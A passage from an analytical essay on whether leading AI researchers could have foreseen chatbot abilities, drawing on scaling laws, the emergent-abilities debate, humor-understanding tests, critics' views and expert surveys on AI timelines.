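Kaplan and colleagues had also published a reason to expect a slowdown. Their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 calculations). They expected the trends to break down by that point, though they said the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3's training took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days and PaLM's about 29,000, going by the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). PaLM had therefore passed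 the most likely breaking point, and performance was still improving. This made further progress more credible than it had been in 2020.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Average performance over many tasks can rise smoothly even if performance on individual tasks doesn't. In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which described how hard it was to predict specific abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had seen only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the full model's score.

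They compared this to the weather, since a forecaster can know a season's average temperature without knowing what any given day will be like. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2020 to economic growth, which is fairly smooth but can't be used to predict which inventions will produce it.

Four months later Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The table gives some of their examples.

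| Task | Model | Parameters when the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Word problems, with written-out reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

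The last case should have worried anyone who was confident about the limits of language models. GPT-3 had done no better than chance at comparing the meanings of words. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because it read text in only one direction or was trained to predict the next token, and they suggested building a model that reads in both directions. Then PaLM, a larger model that works in the same basic way as GPT-3, did better than chance. Blaming the design had been a mistake, and Bengio later made much the same one about ChatGPT.

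Wei and colleagues looked at whether some types of ability were more likely to emerge than others. Among the types of task in BIG-bench, analogies and understanding emotions had some of the highest proportions of tasks on which performance jumped suddenly, and arithmetic had a fairly low one. But most types had fewer than 20 tasks, and the researchers found no clear trend. Model size wasn't the only factor in whether an ability emerged. On 14 tasks, a PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while larger models from Google and OpenAI did not, perhaps because it had better training data. Dozens of tasks were still beyond every model, and the ability to do any of them might have emerged next.

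Even a finished model can have abilities that nobody knows about. Ganguli and colleagues asked their own models to predict from short descriptions whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The models hadn't been trained for this, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program designed to make such predictions. The researchers discovered this only because they thought to ask. This is the strongest argument from before ChatGPT that an encounter with a model could be informative, because a person who asks a new question can get a result that no one has published.

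### Whether the jumps were real

A year after Wei and colleagues' paper, a group at Stanford University argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that an addition usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a correct five-digit answer is p^5. Suppose that p rises steadily over four sizes of model:

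| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that all five are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

The middle column rises evenly, but the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 50-question test, the smallest model would probably get none right and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small versions did better than chance. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-bench appeared under two ways of scoring, both all-or-nothing. They also created sudden jumps in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly.

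Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from the loss when scores would start to rise. Some jumps also remained when they gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later also reported that scores on two collections of exam questions stayed near chance until loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measurements at once. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the jumps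 but not all.

To predict an ability from a smooth curve, researchers have to choose the task in advance and measure it on several smaller models. Nobody could have done that for the paint puzzle, because Hinton hadn't made it up yet. So an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, went too far in concluding that artificial general intelligence "Will Be Foreseeable", even if every jump comes from the scoring. Chatbot users also care about the all-or-nothing score, since a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. The sudden improvement is real for them, although a researcher with the right measurements might have seen it coming.

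### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI tried to make such predictions for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, its researchers fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, where C is computing power and c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. These models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that the formula had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

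The researchers also predicted an ability, which was writing short computer programs. They used the average of −ln(pass rate), where a model's pass rate on a problem is the fraction of its attempts that work, and found that this average shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each time computing power grows tenfold. To take invented numbers, suppose that the average is 2.0 for a small model and falls by 40% with each tenfold increase. After three such increases it is

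2.0 × 0.6^3 ≈ 0.43,

so the typical pass rate rises from e^−2.0 ≈ 14% to e^−0.43 ≈ 65%. OpenAI made its real predictions before training had finished, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and they were mostly good.

But the researchers had chosen conditions that made success likely. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 still did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method also works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally, because nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate too low to measure. It therefore can't predict when an ability will first appear.

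OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this, which suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it reversed the trend.

The report gives no advance predictions for the exam results that made GPT-4 famous. These results didn't all improve together, so nobody could have worked them out from a single figure for loss. On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at the 88th. GPT-4's score rose from 30 to 60 points out of 150 in one high-school mathematics contest, but fell from 36 to 30 in the contest for younger students. The two models got the same grade on an English language exam.

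For broad tests, a much cruder method would have worked fairly well: extending a straight line through past scores. The best published scores on the 57-subject test were 60% for Gopher in December 2021, 67.5% for Chinchilla in March 2022 and 75.2% for a specially trained PaLM in October 2022, a rise of about 1.5 percentage points a month. All three were public before ChatGPT came out. Someone who extended the line by five months would have expected about 83% in March 2023, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The line rests on only three scores, and the trend could not have lasted, since it would have passed 100% within another year or so.

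### Predicting abilities from loss since then

Researchers have since tried to predict abilities from loss, with mixed success. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains one obstacle, which is that a model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. The model answers correctly if it gives the right option more probability than any other. If a larger model raises the right option from 30% to 40% but also raises one wrong option from 25% to 45%, it now gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer.

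*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same computing power can also differ in ability if their training text differs. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in design or in how they split text into tokens. This would help a laboratory judge whether a cheaper design would do as well as an existing model. It helps less with a model whose loss is lower than any before it, because nobody has yet seen what abilities come with such a loss. *Neural Neural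 Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

If specialists can't reliably predict a new model's abilities in 2026, Hinton and Bengio were hardly careless in failing to do so in 2022. They could have expected GPT-4 to have a lower loss and higher average scores, but no available method would have given them a list of what it could do.

### What each of them could have seen

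The pre-ChatGPT research described here was public at the time, except for OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4. But reading about a model was easier than using one. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues reported that the largest freely downloadable language model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Academics could use some larger models, but usually had to pay a company for access. Larger free models were released later that year.

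Bengio could therefore have tried GPT-3, as Christopher Potts did in 2020. But when Schaeffer and colleagues did their analysis in 2023, outsiders still couldn't put questions to PaLM or the other families of models with supposedly emergent abilities. Bengio had to judge PaLM by test scores and by examples that Google had chosen, and he might reasonably have wondered how many bad answers the company had left out. ChatGPT let him choose the questions himself. An expert who had discounted the published examples because they were hand-picked could learn from ChatGPT that they were not flukes.

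Hinton had less excuse than Bengio for being surprised. He worked at Google, so he was better placed to see PaLM's answers before they were public and to ask colleagues how they had obtained them. Even if he learned of the joke explanations only when Google announced them, he had almost eight months to think about them before ChatGPT appeared.

People at OpenAI knew more than either man. They had the forecast of GPT-4's loss, and then the model itself, while everyone else was still getting used to its predecessors. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could no longer place the newest model on the published curves, which is why Bengio had to guess how OpenAI had made it. Using the model became more valuable as evidence in 2023 because there was less published data to compare it with.

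### How much of the surprise was foreseeable

The broad development that alarmed Bengio was foreseeable. He said most researchers had thought systems as competent as ChatGPT were 10 or 20 years away. That estimate might have been fair in 2019, but it was hard to defend after GPT-3 and harder still after PaLM. Sam Bowman, for example, saw where AI was heading from test results alone.

Particular abilities were much harder to foresee, but it is easy to read too much into such surprises. Suppose a researcher lists 100 things that language models can't yet do and gives the next model a 10% chance of doing each one. She should expect it to do about ten. Each of those ten will have seemed unlikely, and she may be astonished to see one of them in a conversation. But if the total is about ten, as she expected, she has no reason to change her timeline. If the model did 30, she would have learned something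 important.

The paint puzzle is an example. Hinton was right that nobody could have been sure GPT-4 would solve it, but he could have expected GPT-4 to solve some puzzles that earlier models couldn't. He tells us about this one because GPT-4 solved it. The same applies to the joke, unless he really had chosen it as a test beforehand. In that case, it was a single prediction rather than one of 100 possible surprises.

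In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear as abruptly as arithmetic had, and that companies might release a model without knowing what it could do. A pleasant conversation with a chatbot would not have suggested this danger. It bears on the conditional risk because people can't easily prepare for an ability they don't know a system has. A researcher who took the warning seriously would have had reason to worry about the unpredictability itself, whatever the next model could do.

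## Whether explaining a joke or talking well shows understanding

Hinton may have learned something new from PaLM's explanations of jokes, because nobody could have predicted from its test scores how well it would explain one. He took the explanations as proof that the program understood what it read. But a program might also explain a joke well by repeating an explanation from its training text or by filling in a familiar pattern.

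Some people use "understanding" to mean a conscious experience, and a chatbot's answers can't show whether it has one. A simpler definition is enough for judging what AI can do. Someone understands a kind of joke if they can explain why new examples of it work and can tell when something isn't a joke. Researchers can test whether machines have both abilities.

### PaLM's explanations

Google's researchers showed PaLM two jokes with explanations, then asked it to explain a third. In the example from Narang and Chowdhery's announcement, Google has hired an eloquent whale for its chip team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM replied that "pod" can mean either a group of whales or a group of Google's chips.

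The worked examples showed what kind of answer to give, such as naming both meanings of a word to explain a pun. PaLM still had to find the word and its meanings.

The researchers wrote the test jokes themselves, so PaLM had presumably never read them. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes* (2022) quotes their caveat that the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations. Nearly every joke a person hears also shares such premises with older jokes, so this hardly counts against PaLM.

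It matters a great deal that the jokes were new. Suppose a model that understands puns correctly explains 80% of the ones it hasn't seen, and a model that only matches patterns explains 5%. One correct explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 in favor of understanding. But if the training text contained the joke and its explanation, either model would probably get it right, say 95% of the time. If q is the chance that the training text contained them, the likelihood ratio is

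[0.80 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × q] ÷ [0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × q].

The table shows what this does to someone who began with a 20% credence that the model understands puns.

| Chance that the training text contained the joke | Likelihood ratio | Credence after one good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 5.8 | 59% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 30% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 21% |

I made these numbers up, but any similar ones would show the same collapse. Google's researchers kept their test near the top of the table by writing new jokes.

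They did less to rule out lucky answers. Narang and Chowdhery don't say how many jokes PaLM explained badly, and a later paper on humor calls this part of the PaLM research a "qualitative exploration", meaning that the researchers looked at examples without scoring them. Suppose a team tries 20 jokes and publishes the best answer. A pattern-matching model with a 5% chance on each joke will get at least one right with probability

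1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

A model that understands puns is almost certain to get at least one of 20 answers right, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, and the 20% credence rises to 28%. There is no sign that Google discarded 19 bad answers for every good one. But readers couldn't tell from the published examples how reliable PaLM was. Hinton could have found out by giving it 20 jokes of his own.

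### Tests with many jokes

Other researchers soon ran larger tests. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times and got 1,008 jokes, because one prompt sometimes produced several. The same 25 jokes made up more than 90% of the total, and four of them made up about half. The most common was about a scarecrow that won an award for being outstanding in its field. All 25 were already on the internet.

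ChatGPT gave good explanations of 23 of the 25 jokes. This is much weaker evidence than PaLM's explanation of the whale joke, because ChatGPT may well have read explanations of these jokes. Its mistakes are more informative. Asked why it's funny that a chicken crossed the playground to get to the other slide, ChatGPT said that "slide" could also mean a slide in baseball. It missed the reference to the chicken that crossed the road, although it had explained that joke well.

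ChatGPT also explained failed jokes as if they made sense. In one that it had written itself, a cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". ChatGPT said this was a pun on "categorized" and that the cookie was trying to fit into a certain category. A person who understood puns would have said that the joke made no sense. An eloquent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding if the program would explain nonsense just as eloquently.

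Jentzsch and Kersting then changed the 25 jokes to find out which features made ChatGPT call them jokes. When they removed the wordplay but kept the question-and-answer form and the silly subject, ChatGPT still called roughly half of them jokes. When they kept the wordplay but rewrote each joke as a single sentence, it again recognized only about half. It never called something a joke when they had removed two of the three features. They concluded that ChatGPT responded mainly to content and meaning. That seems overstated, given how much the form of the sentence mattered, though form alone wasn't enough for ChatGPT to call something a joke.

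A harder test comes from The New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers write a caption for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of these contests into three tasks. The first was to pick a cartoon's caption from five contest finalists, only one of which was written for that cartoon. The second was to say which of two captions for the same cartoon people had rated more highly. The third was to explain the joke.

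Most language models at the time couldn't see pictures, so they read human-written descriptions of the cartoons, while the human participants saw the originals. The researchers later added results for GPT-4.

| | Matching caption to cartoon | Predicting the crowd's favorite | Predicting the editors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-3 | 57.2% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
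| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

The researchers first gave each of these models five solved examples. They also trained a model on the captions without the cartoons, and it did no better than chance at the matching task, so the captions alone weren't enough to find the answer. The human scores come from only three people, two of whom had worked on the paper. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the contest results, because the magazine publishes the winners.

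One of the researchers wrote 651 explanations, and paid judges compared them with the models' explanations without knowing which was which. The judges preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of pairs. GPT-4's explanations often got the scene wrong. In one cartoon, two cave dwellers in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one says he isn't a big fan of modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation identified the hole, rather than the cave, as the modern architecture.

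But the judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's in 93% of pairs. In a similar earlier comparison, human explanations had beaten those of a specially trained GPT-3 88% of the time. So the share of comparisons in which the machine's explanation beat the human one rose from about one in eight with GPT-3 to about one in three with GPT-4. Hinton was right that machines' grasp of jokes was changing in an important way, although neither model explained jokes as well as a person.

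*A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compares stories by people and by 12 language models, and reports that humor was clearly the hardest quality to achieve. The average model scored 3.4 for it and the best 6.5. The best models weren't significantly worse than the human writers, but each had only ten ratings. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) reports that models struggled to write jokes but were better than paid workers at editing a funny headline so that it was no longer funny, which requires finding what makes it funny. A program, like many people, can therefore recognize how a joke works without being able to write one.

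By 2025 models could usually spot ordinary puns, but they made more mistakes when the wording changed slightly. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), models averaged more than 83% accuracy on existing tests. The researchers then wrote sentences that imitated puns without containing one, as "the math book was sad because it had too many pages" does. Accuracy fell by 50% on these sentences, and by 15% on a set of examples that shared common pun phrasings. Only three models correctly identified the words a pun depended on in more than 70% of cases.

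Puns are also easy to test, because most of them require only a dictionary and some common sense to understand. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes a collection of 600 jokes that also includes topical ones, which make sense only to someone who knows the news or popular culture. Loakman, Thorne and Lin surveyed the field in *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025) and concluded that the best models still fell short of people at making and explaining jokes, and that researchers had studied little besides puns.

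These tests are more than a year old, and newer models probably do better. The altered puns from *Pun Unintended* are also public, so later models may have trained on them. Testing how well the models of late 2026 understand puns will require new puns.

### Predicting text and understanding it

Besides citing jokes as evidence, Hinton argues that training forces language models to understand. He disagrees with people who dismiss chatbots as glorified autocomplete, and told WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that "to do auto-complete properly, you have to understand how the world works". He said that someone choosing the next word of a sentence draws on more or less everything they have ever learned.

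Hinton is certainly right that a program can't explain a joke or talk well by counting which words follow which. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^5 = 10^25 possible sequences of five. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 10^12, so almost every possible sequence was missing from its text. A table of counts would be no help with a new sequence. A network instead turns each word into a set of numbers that stand for its features, and predicts the next word from how those features interact. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, Hinton considers this process understanding and thinks the brain does something similar.

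This explains how a network could come to understand a joke, but not that any particular network does. Training rewards lower average loss, and most tokens are easy to predict without getting any jokes. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on getting a joke. A model that understands gives the right token a 50% probability in those places, and one that doesn't gives it 1%. The difference in loss on each such token is

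ln(0.50 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 3.9,

which spread over 10,000 tokens comes to about 0.0004. The scaling law for GPT-3 predicted a total loss of about 1.6. A model could therefore predict text extremely well on average and still miss every joke. Training would push it toward understanding jokes only weakly, and probably late, after it had exhausted easier ways of reducing loss. This fits the humor tests fairly well, since GPT-4 understood cartoons much better than its predecessors but still made strange mistakes.

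In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the writer says he spends a lot of time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete himself, in the style of a well-trained chatbot. Most people have at some point said something suitable in a meeting without thinking about it, so a suitable remark doesn't prove that the speaker was thinking. Hinton could reply that the writer's remarks are good only because he has spent years understanding statistics. A chatbot could have acquired its habits by reading the remarks of people who understood, so the two cases may differ, and the only way to find out is to ask new questions.

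### Researchers who were less impressed

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has followed AI since the 1960s, thought people were misreading the chatbots' success. When we see a person do one thing well, we guess what else they can do, and we are usually right. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, written in the weeks around GPT-4's release in March 2023, Brooks argues that this habit fails with AI, whose abilities may be extremely narrow. He calls the mistake confusing performance with competence.

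In one of his examples, about a table that didn't fit in a car, ChatGPT said that the table was too small, and then that getting a smaller car might help. A person who could write ChatGPT's better answers would never say this. Brooks had also asked ChatGPT how to fix a software problem on a new Mac. It perfectly explained the method for older Macs, but that method had stopped working.

He gave little weight to reports that GPT-4 felt better than earlier models. He recalled people having the same feeling in the 1990s about chess programs that searched a little deeper than earlier ones, and thought it was natural but not a very useful indicator. He also listed about two dozen earlier technologies that had made people think human-level AI was close. He wondered, though, whether he was now just a grumpy old man matching patterns himself.

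Brooks is right in his main argument, that we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from its success at one task, and this applies to Hinton's inference from one good joke explanation to a superior kind of intelligence. But we can also infer little from a failure, which weakens Brooks's own examples. We would think a person who recommended the smaller car was very dim, but Brooks tells us not to judge machines by that human standard.

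He went further and wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason", whatever the value of n. This was too strong, because the METR curve that Bengio now relies on tracks software tasks that take human engineers hours, and a program can't complete those by producing plausible phrases. In May 2025, according to *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, Brooks still thought that people were extrapolating from fluent language to a much broader competence.

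Melanie Mitchell, who had been calm at Google when Hofstadter was terrified, checked some of the famous results herself. In early 2023 a business school professor praised ChatGPT's answer to a question from his final exam. Mitchell rewrote the question to test the same idea with a different story, and ChatGPT got it wrong. She argued that exams are designed for people, who can usually apply an idea they have explained correctly, and that nobody had shown this to be true of chatbots. *Pun Unintended* similarly makes small changes to questions to distinguish understanding from mere resemblance, a test any user can do in a minute.

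LeCun had a different objection, which was that chatbots lack most of what intelligence consists of. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, a 2024 interview, he named four abilities: understanding the physical world, remembering things over time, reasoning and planning. Language models, he said, either lacked these or had them only "in a very primitive way". He pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second. That makes

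16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes,

or more than 50 times as much data as a large model's training text, which he put at about 2 × 10^13 bytes. He concluded that text alone could never teach a machine what a child knows.

This comparison has the same fault as Hinton's comparison of how fast people and machines share knowledge, because it counts raw data instead of new information. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and blind children grow up intelligent with far less visual data. LeCun's four abilities are a better argument, and they explain how he could use the same chatbots as Hinton and not be alarmed. He could agree that a chatbot explained a joke well and still think it lacked the abilities that matter. But models have become much better at reasoning and planning since 2024, as shown by the longer software tasks they complete.

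Hinton has said this disagreement is a main reason he worries more than LeCun. According to Digital Watch, he said in May 2024 that he thinks AI "really is intelligent already", and that LeCun "thinks a cat's more intelligent".

### Conversation as a mirror

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, tried to explain why intelligent people reached opposite opinions about the same kind of program. In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), he compared three interviews with language models. Blake Lemoine concluded that the model he interviewed was sentient, Hofstadter concluded that his was clueless, and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas found that his seemed to follow a story about other people's feelings. Sejnowski suggested that the model was acting as a mirror, reflecting each interviewer's own intelligence and beliefs.

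This could easily happen, because a program that continues text tends to match its answer to the way the question is asked. Sejnowski said in the Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* that when he talks to ChatGPT, "it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back". To Hinton and Bengio, it would presumably have seemed like another computer scientist.

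The idea that a chatbot mirrors its interviewer's intelligence explains some of Hinton's encounters better than others. ChatGPT needed a hint from him to get all of his Fox News pun, so part of the cleverness was his. But when he asked GPT-4 about painting his rooms, nothing in his question suggested painting the blue ones yellow, so the model must have supplied that idea itself. In the New Yorker tests, the three GPT models also received the same cartoons and the same number of examples, yet their scores in matching captions ranged from 57% to 84.5%, so the improvement must have come from the models.

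Long experience with a chatbot may strengthen the mirror effect. Rothman told WNYC Studios that many people in AI had described noticing a chatbot's mistakes at first and growing more impressed the longer they used it. Bengio went through something like this in the winter of 2022. These people may have been correcting a hasty first impression, but Brooks points out that people also adapt to their machines, as they did when they learned to word search engine queries. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two months has learned which questions it answers well and will see fewer failures even if the program hasn't changed.

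The same doubts apply to fluent conversation in general. *AI and its consequences for the written word* cites the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's saying that what is dimly said is dimly thought. It observes that admirers of chatbots have turned this around into "what is clearly said is clearly thought". The second statement doesn't follow from the first.

Turing made conversation the standard test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge types messages to a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In May 2023 Bengio told O'Brien that language models already passed, at least on the surface. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) confirmed this for three newer models. When the models had suitable instructions, judges were no better than chance at picking out the human, and sometimes worse.

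Jones and Bergen themselves doubt that this measures intelligence. The conversations were short, and to pass, a machine must sound like an ordinary person and hide any unusual knowledge. The result shows that people can mistake a program for a human. This matters for fraud and propaganda, which were Bengio's main concern when he spoke to O'Brien.

Bengio had never thought conversation was all there is to intelligence. He, LeCun, Sejnowski and other researchers wrote *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, which a journal published in March 2023. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They said no AI was close to passing. Bengio signed the pause letter the same month, so he evidently thought AI could be dangerous long before it could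 pass this test.

### Turning conversations into evidence

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the best-known attempt to draw scientific conclusions from talking to a model. They had been using an early version of GPT-4 before its release. They worried that its training text might include the standard benchmarks, so they invented their own questions and followed up on the answers, much as a psychologist might.

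The researchers asked GPT-4, for instance, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, and resting the laptop on the eggs, with the bottle and then the nail on top. ChatGPT had suggested putting the eggs on top of the nail. In another test, GPT-4 wrote computer code that drew a unicorn. The researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it, and it put the horn in the right place. This was a good follow-up because a program that had memorized a drawing of a unicorn wouldn't necessarily be able to identify which lines were the head.

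Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective and informal, and might not meet scientific standards. Critics agreed, and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether the questions were new. They couldn't repeat the experiments either, because the public version of GPT-4 was different from the one tested. The paper includes many failures, but readers can't tell how often GPT-4 would succeed on similar questions.

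A few successes leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds in all of n independent trials, the lowest success rate that has at least a 5% chance of producing that result is

0.05^(1/n).

For one trial this is 5%, for three it is 37%, and for 20 it is 86%. The answer to the paint puzzle alone therefore shows little more than that GPT-4 could solve some puzzles of that kind. Even these figures assume the user reports every trial, not just the most impressive answer.

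Benchmarks are better at measuring rates. Hessel and colleagues collected nearly 400 judgments for each pair of systems they compared, and they could ask GPT-3 and GPT-4 the same questions. But a published benchmark may end up in the next model's training data. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) also defends Turing's format on the grounds that it lets questioners "drill down on perceived weaknesses", which a fixed list of questions does not.

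Hinton could have tested the model's understanding of the paint puzzle further by changing one detail. If yellow paint took three years to fade instead of one, painting the blue rooms yellow would leave them yellow when he wanted them white, so the right answer would be to use white paint. A program that had learned only that puzzles about fading paint have surprising answers would probably still recommend yellow. If a model that understands the puzzle has an 80% chance of answering the new version correctly, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model understands by 8. Hinton may have tried something like this, but the published accounts include only the original question.

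In an afternoon, a researcher could do still better by writing 20 such pairs, recording her predictions and keeping all the chatbot's answers. This would give her some of the advantages of a benchmark, with questions the model couldn't have read beforehand. Encounters in 2023 were rarely like this, though Bengio's search for failures had a similar purpose.

### What Hinton and Ng agreed on

In early June 2023 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, asked people to explain how AI could cause human extinction. "Honestly, I don't get how AI poses this risk", he wrote (Lang 2023, *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*). He then discussed the question with Hinton.

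Ng wrote afterwards in *Does AI understand the world* that they agreed that language models understand the world. But in The Batch's *Medical AI Advances, Chatbots Work the Drive-Thru, ChatGPT Racks Up Server Fees*, he said there was no widely accepted scientific test for whether a system really understands or only appears to. He also discussed the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and people outside think he understands them. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Ng wrote that, similarly, no single neuron in his brain understands machine learning.

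Hinton wanted researchers to agree on whether chatbots understand, because he thought that would help them agree about the dangers. He told Ng that they needed a consensus like the one among climate scientists, because as long as experts disagreed, other people could pick whichever opinion suited them. In October 2023 he told CBS News that "because they understand, we need to think hard about what's going to happen next".

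Ng's case suggests that agreeing on whether the models understand wouldn't do much to settle the dispute about danger. He accepted that they understand and still rejected the danger. In October 2023, months after the conversation, he was saying that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Marcus held the opposite combination of views. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he wrote that Hinton thought neural networks understood the world and that he himself did not, but that they were both "really, deeply worried about AI". One of Marcus's worries was misinformation, which a program can spread without understanding it.

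## Surveys and forecasts before and after ChatGPT

If Hinton and Bengio saw something in chatbots that any expert could have seen, other AI researchers should have changed their minds at about the same time. Surveys suggest that many came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their estimates of how dangerous it would be hardly changed. Some forecasters had shortened their timelines months before ChatGPT's public release.

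### Two surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace leads a recurring survey of AI researchers at the research group AI Impacts. One round ran from June to August 2022, soon after Google announced PaLM. Her team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The next round took place in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out. The team extended it to six conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

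In both rounds, the researchers asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They call this high-level machine intelligence. They told respondents to consider only whether such machines would be feasible, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime.

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within eight years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% at 2060 in the 2022 survey and at 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 2059, but later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year. The average can hide a lot of disagreement. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance of such machines by 2047 and the other half gave a 10% chance, the average would be 50%, even though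 no respondent gave that estimate.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
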